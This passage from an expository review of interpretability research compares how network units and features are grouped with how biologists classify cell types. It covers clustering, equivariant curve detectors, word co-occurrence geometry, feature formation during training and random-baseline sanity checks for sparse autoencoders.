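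Silencing one cluster impaired performance only on tasks with a delayed response. It disrupted the network's states during the response but hardly changed them while the stimulus was present, so the cluster contributed to a stage that several tasks shared. Much larger networks also reused motifs, which suggests that a lack of units did not cause the sharing.

Driscoll and colleagues also showed that clustering units can miss groups that exist. When a unit's activity could not be negative, each unit usually took part in only a few task periods, and clustering worked. When activity could range from −1 to 1, Yang and colleagues' clustering method found no clear groups. The task periods were still related in much the same way, but the groups lay along directions that each involved many units. Interpretability researchers look for features in directions for a similar reason.

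The exact borders between clusters remain uncertain even where the method works. Driscoll and colleagues had to choose arbitrarily where to cut the tree that grouped units by similarity, and they sometimes silenced several clusters together.

### More recent networks

The design of a network seems to partly determine whether units with similar responses also have similar connections. *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) compares ordinary networks with networks in which each unit either excites or inhibits others, as neurons in the cortex do. On a task with two choices, researchers grouped the units by the choice they responded to more strongly. In the network with separate excitatory and inhibitory units, members of a group excited one another and inhibited the other group. An ordinary network showed no clear difference between connections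 within and across groups.

How researchers look for populations can also influence what they find. *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning* (2025) reports four populations that consistently appeared in networks trained by reward. One was active in both contexts of a decision task, two preferred opposite stimuli, and one was silent. The researchers used idealised templates to assign units to these populations, so the consistent appearance of the four is weaker evidence than if a search without templates had found them.

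Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, instead grouped individual weights by what they do. They trained feedforward networks to calculate *a* + *b*, *ab*, *a*², *b*² and *a*(*a* + *b*) from the same pair of inputs. They silenced one weight at a time and measured how each of the five answers changed. For each calculation, they kept roughly the quarter of the weights that mattered most, or fewer in networks trained to use few weights, and set the rest to zero.

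The remaining weights still performed their own rule well but did worse on the others. This is a stronger test than silencing a group, because it shows that the group can do most of the computation without the weights outside it. The team also connected some of these groups in a new way and recovered a combined calculation without further training. If a group still works in a new arrangement, its role does not depend entirely on its original connections.

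The groups were much more specialised in the later layers than in the first, where many weights contributed to several rules. The set-up may explain part of this difference, since each rule had its own outputs and the later weights are closer to them. The finding still suggests that searching for one group per task could work near a network's output but fail near its input.

A simplified network can solve the original task without having kept the full computation. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes networks that learned to track their position from their speed. Researchers rebuilt the connections from only the strongest patterns. Five were enough to track position at the training speeds, though the results were noisy. Stopping accurately took more than 224 patterns, and coping with new speeds took more than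 128. A network redrawn from a single cloud could likewise work on the trained inputs but fail on new ones, so researchers should test it on both before concluding that the computation needs only one population.

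## What could hold a group of network features together?

When several features of a network seem to belong together, researchers would like to know whether to expect the same group in another network, or after further training. Neuroscientists can often answer this kind of question about cells, because transcription factors keep a neuron's properties together and animals inherit the programme that produces its type. A network has no genes, so something else would have to explain why some of its features resemble each other. The explanation could be a symmetry in the training data, a regularity in how words occur together, or the course of training. The group could also be a product of the SAE used to find it.

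### Copies produced by symmetry

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, describe families of units in InceptionV1 that are transformed copies of one detector. Ten units, for example, detect curves at different angles. If the image turns by the angle between two neighbouring detectors, each should respond as its neighbour did before. The general condition is called equivariance:

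*f*(*g* · *x*) = *g* · *f*(*x*)

Here *x* is the image, *f*(*x*) is the list of ten responses, and *g* is a rotation. On the left, *g* turns the image, and on the right it moves every response along the list. Ten evenly spaced detectors would be 36° apart, so if a curve gave the responses (0, 2, 9, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), turning it by 36° should give (0, 0, 2, 9, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Researchers checked this by rotating images that activate one curve detector and recording the responses of the others, and the condition held at least approximately.

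The weights have the same symmetry. Each curve detector gets positive weights from earlier detectors of curves at the same angle and negative weights from those at the opposite angle, and this pattern rotates with the detector's orientation. Someone who has worked out how one detector is built can therefore predict the weights of the others. The symmetry is probably less exact in general, because Olah and colleagues picked four detectors with clean weights for this example.

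The likely cause is that photographs contain curves at every angle, and a network has to detect them all to recognise objects. The content of photographs would also explain why the kind of copy changes with depth. Rotated copies are common in the early layers, but in the middle layers they are largely replaced by mirrored pairs, such as detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog snouts. Photographs show dogs facing both ways but seldom upside down. The network's size and design also matter. *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023) reports more learned equivariance with data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), but also with smaller networks and with convolutional designs, which apply the same weights at every position in an image.

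Olah and colleagues also trained a network whose design forced half the units to have 16 rotated copies. It classified images very badly because it had not been tuned, but it learned counterparts of InceptionV1's curve detectors and of its detectors for fur and object boundaries. This supports the claim that the ten curve detectors are versions of one feature. It cannot show that the data produce the copies, because the design of this network imposed them.

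Because InceptionV1 is convolutional, one unit replaces tens of thousands of copies at different positions. Olah and colleagues consider this a big advantage over neuroscientists, who have to deal with all the copies. To extend their comparison, a single curve unit is like a retinal cell type whose cells tile the retina, while the family of ten curve units is more like the four direction-preferring types that Baden and colleagues' clustering merged.

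Some families are missing a copy, and some members are wired slightly differently from the rest. Symmetry also explains only families of transformed copies, so it can't explain why a latent for Dallas would belong with one for Texas, since neither is a rotated version of the other.

### Regularities in how words occur together

Many groups in language models may instead reflect which words appear near each other. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, used this to explain why the months form a circle. For words *i* and *j*, they compare how often the two occur near each other, *P*(*i*, *j*), with how often they would by chance, *P*(*i*)*P*(*j*):

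*M*(*i*, *j*) = (*P*(*i*, *j*) − *P*(*i*)*P*(*j*)) / ½(*P*(*i*, *j*) + *P*(*i*)*P*(*j*))

The result is 0 for words that occur together as often as chance predicts, and positive for words that occur together more often. Simple word-embedding models such as word2vec, which give each word one fixed list of numbers, learn only from how often words occur together. If the lists are long enough, the dot product of two words' lists (the sum of the products of matching entries) is close to *M*.

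In real text, *M* for two months depends almost entirely on the interval between them, so April and June have about the same value as October and December. Karkada and colleagues proved that this symmetry makes the months form a closed loop. To see why, suppose that a season's name occurs near itself three times as often as chance predicts, near the neighbouring seasons as often as chance predicts, and near the opposite season a third as often. The values of *M* are then 1, 0 and −1. The lists (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) for spring, summer, autumn and winter have these values as their dot products, and any other solution is a rotation or reflection of this one. The seasons therefore lie on a circle, although the model learned only how often pairs of words occur together.

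For a sequence with two ends, such as the years of history, the theory predicts an open curve with ripples. The predicted shapes matched those in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the internal representations of large language models. The proof covers only the embedding models, so the match suggests, but does not establish, that language models acquire the shapes in the same way.

The loop of months also persisted, in embeddings of moderate size, when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months. Their explanation is that the time of year affects how often many other words occur. "Snow", for instance, presumably appears more often near some months than others, and enough such words can put the months in order without any direct link between them. This is close to the mechanism that Boyd required of a natural kind, since one underlying cause accounts for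 many similarities. But the cause is in the world that the text describes, and it affects the network only through the text.

The theory predicts where the months or days lie, but it does not require a network to use the points between them. It is therefore compatible with Gupta and colleagues' finding that the days of the week are seven discrete states arranged in a ring.

### The order in which features form

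Biologists also group cells by lineage. To look for something similar in a network, researchers have to follow features across checkpoints, the copies of the network saved during training. Training a separate SAE on each checkpoint works poorly, because even two SAEs trained on the same network learn partly different latents.

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by fitting one dictionary to the readouts of 32 checkpoints at once. The readout is the network's final matrix, which has a row of weights for every token. The dot product of a row with the last activation gives that token's score as the next token. Each latent in the dictionary has a direction for each checkpoint, which the rows of several tokens share, so the latent also picks out a group of tokens. The length of the direction shows how strong the latent was at that checkpoint.

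In three Pythia models, the readout reorganised between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. Over the same period, simple classifiers became able to recognise word categories, such as animal nouns, from the rows alone. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) followed activations in Pythia-1B from 1 billion to 286 billion tokens of training. Early latents tended to detect particular tokens. Later ones detected grammatical groups, such as nouns formed from verbs, while many low-level latents faded.

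If this order is typical, it is the reverse of embryonic development, in which cells start out general and become specialised. Features also do not divide as cells do, so a family of narrow features need not descend from a broad one. Appearing at the same time is therefore weaker evidence that two features are related than a shared lineage is for two cells.

The timing also depends on settings unrelated to meaning. He and colleagues trained small models from the same starting weights on the same data in the same order, changing only the readout's learning rate. With a higher rate, the readout developed earlier, but the final prediction error hardly changed. They trained each model only once, so chance may account for some of the difference.

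Researchers can also easily date a feature too late if they judge when it formed by the model's answers. After 1,000 training steps, Pythia-1B ranked "is" above "are" as the next word after "The keys to the cabinet". When He and colleagues applied the finished model's readout to the same activation, the ranking reversed. The activation already carried the information that the subject was plural, but the early readout could not yet decode it.

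Some of the continuity comes from the method. The dictionary gives each token one strength per latent throughout training. It can switch a token off at some checkpoints, but it cannot otherwise change the tokens' relative strengths.

### Groups made by the measuring tool

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked how much of an SAE's success depends on what it has learned. They trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B and compared them with three versions in which one part was frozen or constrained and the rest trained normally. The first version froze the decoder directions at random values. The second let the decoder directions change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The third froze the encoder at random values, so chance largely determined which inputs activated each latent.

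The table gives results for one SAE design in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three seeds. The two middle columns give the accuracy of a classifier that recognises a concept, such as positive sentiment, from one latent or five. Causal editing is the kind of test that Hoang and colleagues used on cities and their countries.

| SAE | Variation explained | One latent | Five latents | Causal editing |
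|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The handicapped versions also produced latents that were easy to describe. A language model read a short description of each latent and predicted which texts would activate it. The predictions were right 90% of the time for the trained SAE and 88% of the time for the SAE whose directions stayed near their random starting values.

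Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these measures cannot confirm that an SAE has found meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the measures, not of SAEs. Their summary compares the trained SAE with whichever handicapped version did best on each test, and no single version matched the trained SAE on all of them. Frozen directions did well at recognising concepts but poorly at causal editing. Across all the designs and layers, the trained SAE was significantly better in 20 of 30 comparisons on causal editing and in 21 of 30 on recognising a concept from one latent.

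The version near a random start is also less random than it sounds. Its cosine limit of 0.8 allows each direction to turn by up to 37°. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given feature, and turning it 37° towards that feature gives a cosine similarity of 0.6. The SAE can therefore learn a good deal about a feature without matching it closely. This is only part of the explanation, because when Korznikov and colleagues raised the limit to 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.3, causal editing still scored 0.68.

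Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) add two further qualifications in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. In the other two layers that Korznikov and colleagues tested, every SAE scored close to 0.5 on causal editing, so only the layer 12 results are very informative about that test. The survey also cites an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on sentences in which GPT-2 must identify which of two people receives something. An SAE with frozen directions was markedly worse than trained ones at controlling the answer with a few latents.

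The results for five latents matter most for grouping. Training improved accuracy over the best handicapped version by 0.03 when the classifier used one latent and by 0.05 when it used five. Trained latents thus seem to combine better, though Korznikov and colleagues consider the gap too small to support the idea that SAEs learn features collectively.

Another kind of baseline uses an ordinary SAE on a network with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that SAEs trained on Pythia models with random weights often scored about as well on descriptions and reconstruction as those from trained models. A test with known answers separated trained from random models much better. Shi and colleagues describe a study of a chess-playing model in which latents scored 0.48 for identifying facts about the board, compared with 0.11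 when the model had random weights.

If a result disappears in the baseline with random SAE directions, the dictionary's size and the parts of the SAE that are still trained cannot explain it. If it disappears in the baseline with a random network, it depends on something the network learned. If a baseline does equally well, the latents may still be real, but the score is not evidence that they are.

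Korznikov and colleagues did not test families or supernodes, but the same check would work on them. Researchers could run their grouping program on the latents of a handicapped SAE and see whether the groups look as coherent as those from an ordinary SAE, much as Posani and colleagues clustered artificial neurons from a single cloud. The curve detectors do not need this check, because they are units of the network and nobody used an SAE to find them. The circle of months in word embeddings does not need it either.

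### How features differ from neurons

Features are easier to study than neurons in several ways. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers know every weight of a network and can measure its activations exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and intervene anywhere. Neuroscientists who sample cells with a pipette have to worry about stray RNA and dying cells.

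Researchers can also retrain a network from the same starting point with one thing changed, as He and colleagues did, whereas nobody can rerun a mouse's development. This would allow direct tests of what sustains a family of features. For example, researchers could train an image classifier only on photographs of dogs facing left. If symmetry in the data produces the mirrored pairs, the network should not form detectors for snouts that point right.

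Other differences make features harder to sort. A neuron with a terminal selector actively maintains its identity, but a trained network's weights stay the same only because nobody changes them. If training continued after the network was damaged, it might restore a useful feature, or it might settle on different directions that work equally well.

Features in separately trained networks also lack the shared ancestry that makes human and marmoset neurons alike. If two such networks share a family of features, the cause must be similar data, design or training. This is closer to how birds and bats evolved wings independently. Models fine-tuned from the same original are an exception, because they inherit its weights.

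Perhaps the most serious difficulty is that researchers disagree about what a feature is. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) notes that "feature" sometimes means a part of the network, such as a direction, and sometimes a property of the input, such as being a curve. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. Sorting vehicles by direction or weights may give different groups from sorting contents by meaning.

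What gives a vehicle its content is also disputed. It could be the inputs that activate it, its effects on behaviour, or its relations to other vehicles. The answer affects which features belong together. If effects determine content, Arad and colleagues' latent for producing "hair" belongs with latents that detect the word, but if inputs do, it probably belongs elsewhere.

Williams and colleagues also question whether a network has one correct set of parts. Biologists can treat the firing of a neuron as a single event or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither description is the only true one. On this view, feature splitting is a problem only for those who assume a unique decomposition, and researchers should judge each decomposition by how well it helps them understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue instead that a network has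 a single ideal explanation of its behaviour, and that researchers' explanations are faithful to the extent that their steps match the network's activations.

The argument from levels works well for the base64 latent and the three latents that replace it in a larger SAE, because both descriptions can be true at once. It works less well for two SAEs of the same size that differ only in their random seed. Neither describes the network in finer detail than the other, and both serve the same purpose, so pluralism does not explain why their latents differ.
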